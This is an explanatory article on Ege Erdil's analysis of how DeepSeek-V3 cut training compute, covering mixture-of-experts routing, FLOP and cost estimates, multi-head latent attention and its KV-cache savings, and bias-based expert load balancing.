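# Ege Erdil's analysis of how DeepSeek-V3 improved the Transformer

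## What was Erdil explaining, and how much compute did DeepSeek-V3 save?

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Anyone can download its weights and use them for most purposes. DeepSeek reported benchmark scores close to those of the best public models of that year, and a training run of about 2.8 million GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips used to train AI models). Meta had used eleven times as many GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model about as capable.

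In January 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil published "How has DeepSeek improved the Transformer architecture?" in Gradient Updates, the newsletter of the research organization Epoch AI. The article starts from the fact that V3 reached state-of-the-art results with much less training compute than comparable models. According to *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30* (2025), an entry in a link log, Erdil picked out three changes to the Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about earlier text as it generates new text. A revised mixture of experts lets the model use a small part of itself for each word without the training failures that such designs usually risk. Multi-token prediction trains the model to predict more than one step ahead. Two weeks later Erdil published another article for Epoch AI, "What went into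 training DeepSeek-R1?", which works through the cost of the training run.

### Tokens, layers and experts

A Transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in training it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The network is a stack of layers (61 in V3), each with two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token's representation, which is a list of 7,168 numbers in V3. The feedforward part then transforms each representation without using those of other tokens.

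Meta's Llama 3.1 is a dense model, which means it uses every weight to process every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a standard Transformer that differs little from its predecessors, and credits the performance gains mainly to better data and more training.

A mixture of experts splits the feedforward part into many smaller networks, called experts, and puts a gating module in front of them. *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante* explains that the gate learns which experts to use for a given input, so each token passes through only some of the weights. V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers. The gate sends each token to 8 of them, and every token also goes through one expert that all tokens share. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters (weights), but only 37 billion of them, the active parameters, process any one token.

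Outsiders can check the total because DeepSeek published the model's configuration. Erdil's follow-up multiplies 58 layers by 256 experts per layer by 3 matrices per expert, each with 2,048 by 7,168 weights, and gets 653 billion. These experts hold about 97% of the model's weights, but each of these layers uses only 8 of its 256 experts for any given token.

### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. Most of the work in training is multiplication by weights. When the model makes a prediction, each active weight costs about 2 FLOP per token, one to multiply and one to add. Working backward from the error to find how each weight should change costs about 4 more. This gives the usual rule of thumb:

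training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same rule to a dozen open models and likewise counts only active parameters for mixtures of experts. For V3, which DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which Erdil rounds to 3 × 10²⁴. For Llama 3.1 405B, on about 15 trillion tokens, it gives

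6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta reports using slightly more training compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would correspond to 15.6 trillion tokens under the same rule.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 405 billion | 0.6 |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 15 trillion | 1.01 |
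| Training FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 11.1 |
| GPU-hours | 2.788 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |

The two companies trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the elevenfold gap in FLOP comes from the difference in active parameters, 405 billion versus 37 billion. This comparison gives no evidence that DeepSeek found a way to learn from less data.

The rule ignores the arithmetic of attention itself, which grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, includes it and puts the total compute per token at 250 billion FLOP for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, assuming sequences of 4,096 tokens. This lowers the ratio between the two models' compute per token slightly, to just under ten, and raises V3's total training compute to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

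Some higher estimates of V3's compute come from multiplying GPU-hours by the chip's peak speed and by a guess at the share of that peak the run achieved. A comment in *artemium's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, used a peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and an assumed utilization of 40%. With 2.8 million GPU-hours, this gives about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but 40% turned out to be too high for 8-bit arithmetic. An estimate based on the parameter count is more reliable here because it doesn't require guessing the utilization.

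### Where the savings came from

Training a smaller model is an easy way to cut compute elevenfold, so the question is why DeepSeek-V3's quality did not fall too. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would have used the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same data, but nobody would have expected it to keep up with Llama 3.1 405B. On DeepSeek's published benchmarks, V3 beat Llama by 75.9 to 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, and by 90.2 to 73.8 on the mathematics test MATH-500. (These are scores for the finished chat models, so they also reflect tuning after the main training run.) The same LessWrong commenter thought V3 should beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but wrote that it "would be shocking" if a model with 37 billion active parameters were as smart as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest models available.

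It helps to keep apart several techniques that commentators often credit together with making V3 cheap, because they save different things.

Only the sparse use of experts lowers the number of operations in training. It also lowers the number when the model generates text, because in both cases each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights.

Eight-bit arithmetic speeds up each operation without changing the number of operations. Models were usually trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek used 8 bits (a format called FP8) for much of the calculation, which the chips can do at up to twice the speed and with half the memory. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that the real gain is smaller because parts of the calculation stay at higher precision. Coarser numbers can also make the model learn less well. Zhao and colleagues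 tested for this on models of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before the main run and found a relative loss in accuracy under 0.25%.

Latent attention helps mainly during generation. In training, the model processes whole passages at once and does not have to reread a growing store of past tokens for every new word, so shrinking that store saves little training compute. Multi-token prediction adds some computation to training, but it gives the model a richer learning signal and later allows speculative decoding, in which a component that uses little compute drafts a token ahead and the full model checks it.

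If latent attention and multi-token prediction helped V3 do more with its training compute, they did so by raising quality at a given number of FLOP. Establishing such a gain is harder than counting parameters. DeepSeek's earlier experiments showed clear gains for latent attention over rival methods, but in a follow-up Erdil found it "unclear how much we can trust these results".

### The price of the run

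DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours at a rental price of $2 each. The GPUs were Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Two dollars is a fair market rate. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour and called $2 the general industry trend. Over that range, training V3 would cost about $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

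Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, concluded that one could now train a frontier-class model, by 2024 standards, for less than $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run. It excludes salaries, overhead, the cost of owning the hardware and all earlier experiments, including the 8-bit trials on the 16-billion- and 230-billion-parameter models. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 H100-generation GPUs of several variants, which it shared with the trading firm High-Flyer and used for research, trading and serving customers as well as training. The 2,048 GPUs that trained V3 would be about 4% of that stock.

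The sum also leaves out DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training V3 further. Erdil estimated the extra GPU time at roughly $1 million. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many answers the model generated at each step of that training, so Erdil took the number from an earlier DeepSeek paper and warned that it could easily be off by a factor of two.

### The charge of underreporting

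The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recalls that V3 drew wide attention only after R1 appeared on January 20, 2025. Many people then suspected that DeepSeek had understated its spending, because a Chinese company with restricted access to chips seemed to have matched American laboratories for a few million dollars. Some found it more plausible that DeepSeek had GPUs it hadn't disclosed.

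Erdil called the charge implausible because the reported hours are, if anything, high for this architecture, and wrote that the real mystery was why training was so expensive. Training took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, calculated from the number of active parameters and tokens. DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs ran for about 55 days. Dividing the training FLOP by what those chips could have done at full speed in that time gives the model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed that went into the model's own calculations. Erdil got about 23%, which is unspectacular. We would expect a suspiciously high share if DeepSeek had reported too few hours.

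Skeptics also pointed out that Llama 3 70B took about twice V3's compute and performed clearly worse. Erdil answered that Llama lacked many of DeepSeek's architectural innovations, and he suspected that DeepSeek's data was better too.

Anyone can confirm the 37 billion active parameters from the published files, but DeepSeek is the only source for the 14.8 trillion training tokens. Erdil accepted that figure because other models of this scale used similar amounts. The run could have needed far more GPU-hours than DeepSeek reported only if it used far more text or wasted even more of the chips' capacity than the reported figures imply. Later data from Zhao and colleagues fit the original account. They recorded 272.8 billion tokens a day on the same number of GPUs, a pace at which 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days. These numbers also come from DeepSeek, so they show that the account is consistent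 but can't prove it true. Still, a false account would have had to stay consistent across the model files, the throughput and the chip's known speed, and nobody has pointed to a contradiction.

The 23% needs correcting because Erdil assumed the ordinary plug-in (PCIe) version of the H800, which has a peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. DeepSeek's engineers describe the faster SXM version, whose 8-bit peak is nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. With that peak, Erdil's method gives about 17%. Zhao and colleagues report an MFU of 39% to 44%, depending on how one counts attention. They measure against the chip's 16-bit peak, which is half as high, and they include attention arithmetic that the rule of six omits. Against the 8-bit peak, their figures become 19% to 22%. V3 ran partly in 8 bits and partly in 16, so neither peak is quite the right basis for comparison. The correction doesn't weaken Erdil's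 argument, since a lower MFU makes the reported hours look even more ample.

The comparison with Meta gives about the same result whether compute is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher whom Willison quotes, took the ratio of GPU-hours to mean "~11X less compute", and the FLOP ratio is also about eleven. Each GPU therefore did useful work at about the same rate in both runs, around 330 trillion operations per second. But Meta trained in 16 bits, on H100s whose raw arithmetic speed equals the H800's. DeepSeek's 8-bit arithmetic should have made its rate much higher, so something must have offset that advantage.

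### Why a sparse model wastes its chips

Most of the explanation is the communication between GPUs needed to route tokens to experts, which a dense model doesn't have. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs, in eight machines of eight GPUs each. In each of the 58 expert layers, the gate picks eight experts for a token, the token's representation has to go to the GPUs that hold them, and the results have to come back.

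Erdil estimated how much data the GPUs would have to exchange. Each token's representation has 7,168 numbers at 2 bytes each. Sending it to 8 experts in each of 58 layers, for 14.8 trillion tokens, moves about 10²⁰ bytes. If everything went over InfiniBand, the network between machines, each GPU could receive perhaps 50 gigabytes per second, and 2,048 GPUs would need 11 days and 7 hours. That covers only sending data to the experts in the forward pass. Erdil reckoned that with the experts' outputs sent back and the backward pass included, communication alone could easily take longer than the whole 55-day training run.

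Zhao and colleagues describe several ways DeepSeek reduced the load. GPUs inside one machine are connected by NVLink, which is about four times as fast as InfiniBand, even though the H800's version has less than half the bandwidth of the H100's. The engineers therefore restricted the gate so that a token's eight experts are on at most four machines. The token crosses the slower InfiniBand network once per machine, and NVLink carries copies to the other GPUs there. The engineers also sent the outgoing representations in 8 bits instead of 16. Sending half the bytes with at most half the crossings cuts Erdil's eleven days to under three. The results still return in 16 bits, which takes nearly six days, and if the backward pass takes as long as the forward pass, the total is about 17 days. DeepSeek scheduled much of this traffic to run while the GPUs were calculating.

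Hiding the traffic also took up to 20 of each GPU's processing units away from the model's own arithmetic during training, because they were handling communication. The GPUs worked in a pipeline, with each group handling some of the layers and sometimes waiting for others to finish. The engineers measured this idle time at 2 of the roughly 20 seconds in each training step.

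## How does multi-head latent attention shrink the memory needed to generate text?

V3 generates text one token at a time, and for each new token the attention part of every layer draws on all the tokens before it. Each layer splits this work among 128 attention heads, which run in parallel. A head computes a key and a value for every earlier token, and a query for the newest one. Each is a list of 128 numbers. The head scores each earlier token by taking the dot product of its key and the query, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and outputs the weighted average of the values.

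Later text never changes a token's keys and values, so the model can compute them once and store them in what is called the KV cache. Without it, the model would have to recompute the keys and values of the whole text for every new token.

The cache can become very large. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers with 96 heads each, and its keys and values also have 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each past token takes up

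2 × 128 × 96 × 96 × 2 bytes ≈ 4.7 MB,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. GPT-3 could only handle about 2,000 tokens, but with a context of 100,000 tokens its cache would reach about 470 GB. The weights themselves take only 350 GB at the same precision.

Besides storing the cache, the chip has to read all of it for each new token, and Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe this loading as the bottleneck in generating text from long contexts. An H100 reads its main memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so reading a 470 GB cache would take around 0.16 seconds per token, even if one chip could hold that much. The arithmetic units would be idle for nearly all of that time, because standard attention does only about one operation per byte it reads. Serving many users at once lets the chip read the weights once for every user's next token, but it doesn't help much with the cache,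 because each conversation has its own.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

Before MLA, the usual way to shrink the cache was grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads in 8 groups, which makes its cache 8 times smaller. In the extreme version, multi-query attention (MQA), all heads share one set. Su's *The Tug-of-War Between Cache and Performance* (2024), a blog post on how MLA developed from these methods, explains that so many models settled on 8 groups because servers usually have eight GPUs, so each GPU can take one group.

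Sharing makes sense because heads use overlapping information. If a past token is a person's name, one head may use it to resolve a pronoun and another to choose a verb form, so storing the name separately for each head is wasteful. GQA removes this duplication by giving all heads in a group identical keys and values. The heads can still use different queries, but they have to match them against the same 128-number keys and retrieve information from the same 128-number values.

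### One short vector for all the heads

MLA stores a single list of 512 numbers per token and layer, the latent vector, and derives every head's keys and values from it. To get the latent vector, c, the layer multiplies the token's 7,168-number representation by a learned matrix. Each head then has two learned matrices of its own, A for keys and B for values:

k = A c and v = B c

All heads share c, but because their matrices differ, they can have 128 different keys for the same token.

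If the model did this expansion during generation, it would have to rebuild every head's key and value for every past token at every step. In *The MLA decode speedup hiding in your model card*, a developer who built MLA this way reports that it generated 5,000 tokens per second with a context of 32,000 tokens, compared with 42,000 tokens per second for standard attention.

The remedy is to move the expansion to the other side of the dot product:

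q · (A c) = (Aᵀ q) · c

The left side expands the latent vector of each past token. The right side transforms the query instead, once per new token, and compares the result directly with the stored latents. The same works for values. The head's output is a weighted sum of expanded latents, and the expansion can wait until after the sum:

w₁ B c₁ + w₂ B c₂ + … = B (w₁ c₁ + w₂ c₂ + …)

The model already multiplies each head's output by another matrix, so it can merge B into that matrix. It therefore never computes the full keys and values during generation. In effect, all 128 heads share one set of keys and values, as in multi-query attention (MQA).

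The two sides are exactly equal only with infinitely precise numbers. Su warns that with 16-bit numbers the rounding errors can become noticeable and accumulate over many layers. Engineers usually apply the query matrix and Aᵀ one after the other instead of merging them beforehand, which loses less precision and takes fewer operations.

In training the model can afford to build the full keys and values, because it uses each key for many queries.

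### Why position needs a separate key

The scores described so far don't depend on how far apart two tokens are. Most current models add this information with rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su introduced. RoPE rotates pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. In the dot product, only the difference between the angles matters, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens.

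This breaks the trick above. With Rₙ for the rotation at position n, a query at position t and a key at position i give

(Rₜ q) · (Rᵢ A c) = (Aᵀ Rₜ₋ᵢ q) · c.

The rotation is now between Aᵀ and the query, and it differs for every distance. The model would therefore have to transform the query again for each past token, which takes 128 × 512 = 65,536 multiplications per head, as many as rebuilding the key.

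Su discussed the problem with the DeepSeek team at the time and had no good solution to offer. DeepSeek tried replacing RoPE with ALiBi, a method that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, but it performed significantly worse. The team eventually split the key in two. The part derived from the latent vector has no rotation. A second part, 64 numbers long, comes directly from the token's representation, and the model rotates it and stores it alongside the latent. All heads share this positional key, k′, and each head has 64 extra query numbers, q′, to match it:

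score = (Aᵀ q) · c + q′ · k′

Only the second term involves rotation, so the first can still use the stored latents directly.

### The size of V3's cache

V3 stores 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers:

576 × 61 × 2 bytes ≈ 70 KB per token

*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) finds that multi-head latent attention needs 1,152 bytes per token in each layer, 57 times less than the 65,536 bytes needed by standard attention. The table shows four methods applied to a model with V3's 61 layers and 128 heads.

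| | Numbers per token and layer | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 32,768 | 4.0 MB | 400 GB |
| GQA, 8 groups | 2,048 | 250 KB | 25 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
| MQA | 256 | 31 KB | 3.1 GB |

The 57-fold figure is correct but exaggerates MLA's practical benefit, since hardly anyone was building large models with standard attention by 2024. Even DeepSeek's first language model used GQA. Compared with GQA with 8 groups, MLA reduces V3's cache 3.6-fold. *Speed Always Wins* (2025), a survey of efficient architectures, says MLA has a smaller cache than MQA, but with V3's dimensions MLA's cache is more than twice as large, so its advantage over MQA has to come from quality.

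### Is MLA at least as good as GQA?

According to *1 bookmark for 2025-01-30*, Erdil's original article presented multi-head latent attention (MLA) as a low-rank compression that passes the keys and values of all heads through a much shorter vector, and that maintains quality where grouped-query attention (GQA) is less effective. In the follow-up for Epoch AI, Erdil wrote that MLA cuts the key-value cache without the performance loss associated with GQA and multi-query attention.

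Su doesn't think low-rank compression is the essential point, because GQA does it too. In Llama 3 70B, which uses GQA, each layer turns a representation of 8,192 numbers into 2,048 numbers of keys and values. GQA then copies those numbers to the heads in each group, whereas MLA multiplies its stored vector by separate learned matrices for each head.

*TransMLA* (2025) proves that, at equal cache size, MLA can express everything GQA can and more. GQA copies its stored keys and values to the heads in each group, and copying is equivalent to multiplying by a matrix of zeros and ones. An MLA layer can therefore reproduce a GQA layer exactly if its latent vector is as long as GQA's stored keys and values. GQA can't reproduce every MLA layer, because two heads in a GQA group can't have different keys for the same token.

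The proof compares MLA with GQA at the same cache size, but V3 uses a much smaller cache than GQA normally would. Its 512-number latent is long enough to reproduce GQA with 2 groups, but 8 groups would need 2,048 numbers. V3 also can't exactly reproduce even the 2-group version with RoPE, because GQA rotates entire keys to encode position, while V3 rotates only 64 numbers that all heads share. Finally, the proof covers only what the weights could represent, and training may not find the best setting. It therefore shows that an idealized MLA is no worse than GQA, but we need experiments to know whether the same is true of V3.

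*TransMLA* also describes a method for converting existing models to MLA. In LLaMA-2-7B, the method removed 93% of the cache and made generation ten times faster at a context of 8,000 tokens, though the model needed training on 6 billion tokens to restore comparable benchmark results. LLaMA-2-7B originally used standard attention, so the speedup doesn't measure how MLA compares with GQA.

The DeepSeek-V2 paper of May 2024, which introduced MLA, reported DeepSeek's own experiments. GQA and MQA both did worse than standard attention on one set of models, while MLA did better overall than standard attention on another set. The evidence that MLA beats GQA is therefore indirect. Erdil gave no reason to doubt these results, but an obvious one is that DeepSeek was testing its own invention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) treats MLA as already validated by the V2 work.

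Su later ran independent tests on models of roughly one billion parameters, in *The Road to Transformer Upgrades*. MLA reached a loss (prediction error, so lower is better) of 2.721 while storing 576 numbers per token in each layer. A GQA model with 2 groups reached 2.708 while storing 512. It was modified to have wider heads than usual and to use each stored vector as both key and value. The gap is small, and the GQA model had about 5% more parameters, but the result suggests that much of MLA's quality comes from features that other designs can also use. According to Su, the likely ones are wide heads, rotating only part of each key, and using the same vector for keys and values.

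These tests did not give each method the same amount of computation. Su (2025) concluded in *Transformer Upgrade Path* that, with equal resources for training and inference, MLA is "likely the best-performing Full Attention variant", where full attention means that each token attends to all earlier ones. Based on the derivation above, the reason may be that MLA's heads compare only 192 numbers per token in training (128 plus 64 for position), which takes little computation, but work on 576 during generation. An MQA model that had 576-number heads from the start reached a lower loss than MLA in Su's tests (2.677), but it needed 1.17 billion parameters, compared with MLA's 0.89 billion.

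*GQLA* (2026) tests a compromise in which groups of eight heads share their expansion matrices, so that the same trained model can run either in MLA's compact form or as ordinary GQA. This design's loss was close to MLA's at every scale tested, differing by 0.0041 at the largest scale with the same number of training tokens. So at these scales MLA gained little from giving each head its own matrices.

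*MLAfication* (2026) compared the generation speed of MLA, using a 512-number latent, with that of GQA in twelve settings. MLA generated 1.03 to 1.55 times as many tokens per second as GQA. Switching GQA from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers made it 1.09 to 1.50 times as fast, and MLA was faster than this 8-bit version in eight settings. MLA speeds up generation by much less than its reduction in cache size might suggest.

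### What the smaller cache costs

MLA reduces memory traffic by doing more arithmetic. McCormick (2025) points out that sharing one set of latents among the heads doesn't reduce the arithmetic, since every head still has to use them. For each past token, a V3 head does 576 multiplications to get the score and 512 to add up the latents. That makes 1,088 in total, compared with 256 for a standard head with 128-number keys and values.

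Across 128 heads and 61 layers, that comes to 8.5 million multiplications per past token. V3's active weights need 37 billion multiplications for each new token, so attention needs as many as the weights do at a context of about 4,400 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, with 64 heads in each of 80 layers, the same calculation gives 53,000 tokens. These results are close to Erdil's figures of about 5,000 and 50,000. Because the average context during DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training was around 4,000 tokens, Erdil counted 4 FLOP per active parameter for each token generated, instead of 2.

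The extra arithmetic adds little time as long as the chip would otherwise be waiting for memory. Erdil described V3 as unusual because arithmetic limits it at long contexts, but on an H100 or H800 the arithmetic and memory limits are quite close. MLA does about 240 operations per byte of cache, and the chip can do around 330 16-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Checking two drafted tokens at once, as in speculative decoding, doubles the work per byte and makes arithmetic the limit.

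MLA is at a disadvantage on a chip with slower arithmetic. Nvidia's H20, designed for export to China, has fast memory but only a fraction of the H800's arithmetic speed. *GQLA* found that the compact MLA form was faster on a single H800, but the GQA form was faster on a single H20-3e, a version of the H20 with more memory.

MLA is also hard to divide among chips. Operators often split a layer's heads across several GPUs so that each reads only part of the weights and cache. With GQA and eight GPUs, each GPU can hold one group's keys and values, which take 512 bytes per token and layer. With MLA, every head needs the whole latent vector, so every GPU has to load the complete cache, as Liu and colleagues explain. Each GPU then loads 1,152 bytes per token and layer, more than twice as much as with GQA, even though the full MLA cache is 3.6 times smaller than the full GQA cache.

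Operators can avoid the duplication by giving each GPU different conversations, but then each GPU has to read all the attention weights. Other designs split the latent. *Speed Always Wins* describes one that cuts it into segments, such as two halves, and assigns a separate group of heads to each. The GQA form in *GQLA* needs 640 bytes per token per layer on each of eight GPUs. On eight H20-3e chips, this form raised the throughput of a converted model with 671 billion parameters by 22% to 35% for inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens.

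### Did later models keep MLA?

MLA adoption was slow at first. In February 2025, *TransMLA* noted that many major providers still relied on GQA and had no public plans to switch. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used MLA when it was released that July, as did Mistral Large 3 in December. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, also released in 2025, stayed with GQA.

DeepSeek kept MLA through V3.2, released in December 2025, and added sparse attention, according to the configuration table in the online explainer *DeepSeek V4*. A small indexer module scores the past tokens, and the attention heads use only the highest-scoring ones. This reduces the amount of arithmetic, since the main attention calculation no longer grows with the full length of the text.

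V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, replaced MLA with a new design. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists only the mixture of experts and multi-token prediction as inherited from V3. The new attention shortens the cache by merging several tokens into one entry, and layers alternate between two ways of doing this. In V4-Pro, the larger of the two models, some layers merge every 4 tokens and let each query use the 1,024 most relevant entries, according to the technical notes in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The others merge every 128 tokens and use all the entries. Both kinds also keep a short window of recent tokens uncompressed.

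V4 keeps much of MLA's logic. All heads read the same entries, and each entry serves as both key and value, as the latent vector does when V3 generates text. V4 in effect trains this compact form directly, without separate matrices to expand the entries for each head. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) ran the smaller V4-Flash on software written for sparse MLA.

V4 no longer needs the separate positional key because it rotates the last 64 numbers of each entry instead. Each entry is also used as a value, so this rotation would leave traces of absolute position in the head's output. The model therefore applies a reverse rotation to that output, so that only the distance between tokens matters.

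MLA makes each cache entry smaller but still stores one for every token, so V3's design would need about 70 GB for a context of a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that at this length V4-Pro needs 10% of V3.2's cache and 27% of its operations per generated token. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size it would be with GQA using 8 groups and 16-bit numbers. Part of that saving comes from storing most of each entry as 8-bit numbers, which nearly halves the cache.

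## What did DeepSeek change in expert routing and in next-token prediction?

V3's sparse design only helps if the model makes good use of all 256 experts in each layer, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that. The gate, which most papers call the router, has one learned vector for each expert and scores the expert by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's representation. Vector Institute's *Mixture-of-Experts* describes the standard design, in which a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The k experts with the highest probabilities process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the probabilities. V3 instead converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, picks eight experts, and rescales their scores to add up to one.

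### How early luck becomes routing collapse

Only the chosen experts process a token, so only they learn from it. An expert that happens to get more tokens at the start improves faster, so training raises its scores and it gets still more tokens. Eventually a few experts handle nearly all the tokens and the rest stay close to useless, which researchers call routing collapse.

A toy model with two experts, A and B, shows how quickly this can happen. Each token goes to one expert. Tokens differ in which expert suits them, and we can spread these preferences evenly from −1 (B suits it much better) to +1 (A does). A also has a general advantage g, which the router adds to every token's preference. A token goes to A if the total is above zero, so A's share of the tokens is (1 + g) / 2. Suppose g starts at 0.02 by chance, and that each training step increases it by a tenth of the difference between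 the two experts' shares. That difference is g itself, so g grows by 10% per step:

| Training step | A's advantage g | Tokens going to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 51% |
| 20 | 0.13 | 57% |
| 30 | 0.35 | 67% |
| 40 | 0.91 | 95% |
| 42 | above 1 | 100% |

From then on B gets no tokens, so it can't improve and win any back.

Milder imbalance also causes problems. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that rarely used experts get too little training signal, while heavily used ones become bottlenecks. V3's experts are spread across different GPUs, so the GPUs with less-used experts have to wait for the busiest GPU.

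### The penalty and its price

The usual remedy is to add a penalty for imbalance to the prediction error that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that went to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gave that expert, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With two experts and an even split, the part after λ is 2 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 1. If 80% of the tokens and of the probability go to one expert, this part rises to 1.36.

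The penalty is the same regardless of why the split is uneven. Suppose 80% of the text in a batch is program code, and A is the better expert for code. The prediction loss pushes the router to send all the code to A, while the penalty pushes it to send some to B. Both terms change the same router weights. If λ is too small, routing may collapse, and if it is too large, balancing the load makes the model less accurate.

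### Balancing with a bias

DeepSeek's alternative comes from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), by Wang and colleagues. Each expert gets a bias, a number that the router adds to that expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, the bias goes down if the expert received more tokens than average and up if it received fewer. The adjustment was 0.001 per step for most of V3's training, and DeepSeek froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens.

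The bias affects which experts the router chooses, but not how much their outputs count. Suppose the router has to choose two of these three experts:

| | Score | Bias | Score + bias | Chosen? | Weight of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.56 | yes | 0.60 / 1.10 = 55% |
| Expert 2 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | no | – |
| Expert 3 | 0.50 | +0.07 | 0.57 | yes | 0.50 / 1.10 = 45% |

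Expert 3 is selected because of its bias, but expert 1 still has more influence on the result because its original score was higher. The bias adjustment is separate from the training that reduces prediction error, so it adds no competing term to the loss.

In the toy model, moving each expert's bias by 0.005 per step stops the collapse. The split is 50.2% to 49.8% after two steps, and it stays within half a percentage point of even after that.

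In *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Han and Zhong (2025) analyze the rule as a way of solving an assignment problem. The biases work much like prices, which rise for crowded experts until some tokens go to other experts. They prove that, in a simplified setting where the scores stay fixed, the rule shifts tokens from overloaded to underloaded experts and brings the loads close to balance.

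DeepSeek calls the method "auxiliary-loss-free", but V3 kept a small penalty, applied within each sequence (one continuous stretch of training text), to prevent extreme imbalance. DeepSeek set the penalty's strength to 0.0001.

### What the balancing experiments showed

Wang and colleagues tested the bias rule on models with up to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert received 52% more tokens than average with the penalty and 4% more with the bias. Prediction improved much less, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, falling from 7.97 to 7.92.

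The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report repeats the comparison at two larger sizes. The smaller model had 15.7 billion parameters and trained on 1.33 trillion tokens. The larger model had 228.7 billion parameters and trained on 578 billion tokens.

| | Small, penalty | Small, bias | Large, penalty | Large, bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 68.3 | 67.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 37.3 | 39.3 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
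| HumanEval (programming) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.1 | 29.6 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 10.9 | 11.1 | 37.2 | 39.6 |

With the larger model, the bias method did better on eight of ten measures, tied on one and did worse on MMLU. The biggest gain, 6.1 points on HumanEval, is one of the least certain because that test has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to ten problems. The gain on GSM8K is more convincing because that test has over 1,300 problems.

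A further experiment in the same report suggests that the main problem was requiring balance within every sequence, rather than the penalty itself. DeepSeek trained models of about one billion parameters in three ways. The loss was 2.258 with a penalty that enforced balance within every sequence, and 2.253 with either the bias method or a penalty that enforced balance only across the whole batch. For models of 3 billion parameters, the loss was 2.085 with the first method and 2.080 with the other two.

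A batch contains many sequences on different subjects, so balancing expert use across the batch lets code and poems each use their own experts. Balancing within each sequence would force a page of code to use the poetry experts as well. The bias rule also allows specialization, because it is based on token counts over the whole batch. In small-scale experiments with text from known subject areas, balancing over more sequences gave a better trade-off between balance and specialization.

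Alibaba's Qwen team reached a similar conclusion in early 2025 and used a penalty computed across the global batch for Qwen3. Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.5 adopted DeepSeek's bias method. Both approaches have produced strong models, and *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* and *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) treat both as established methods. The bias method still has a practical advantage, because developers who use it don't have to find a λ large enough to balance the experts but small enough not to hurt prediction.

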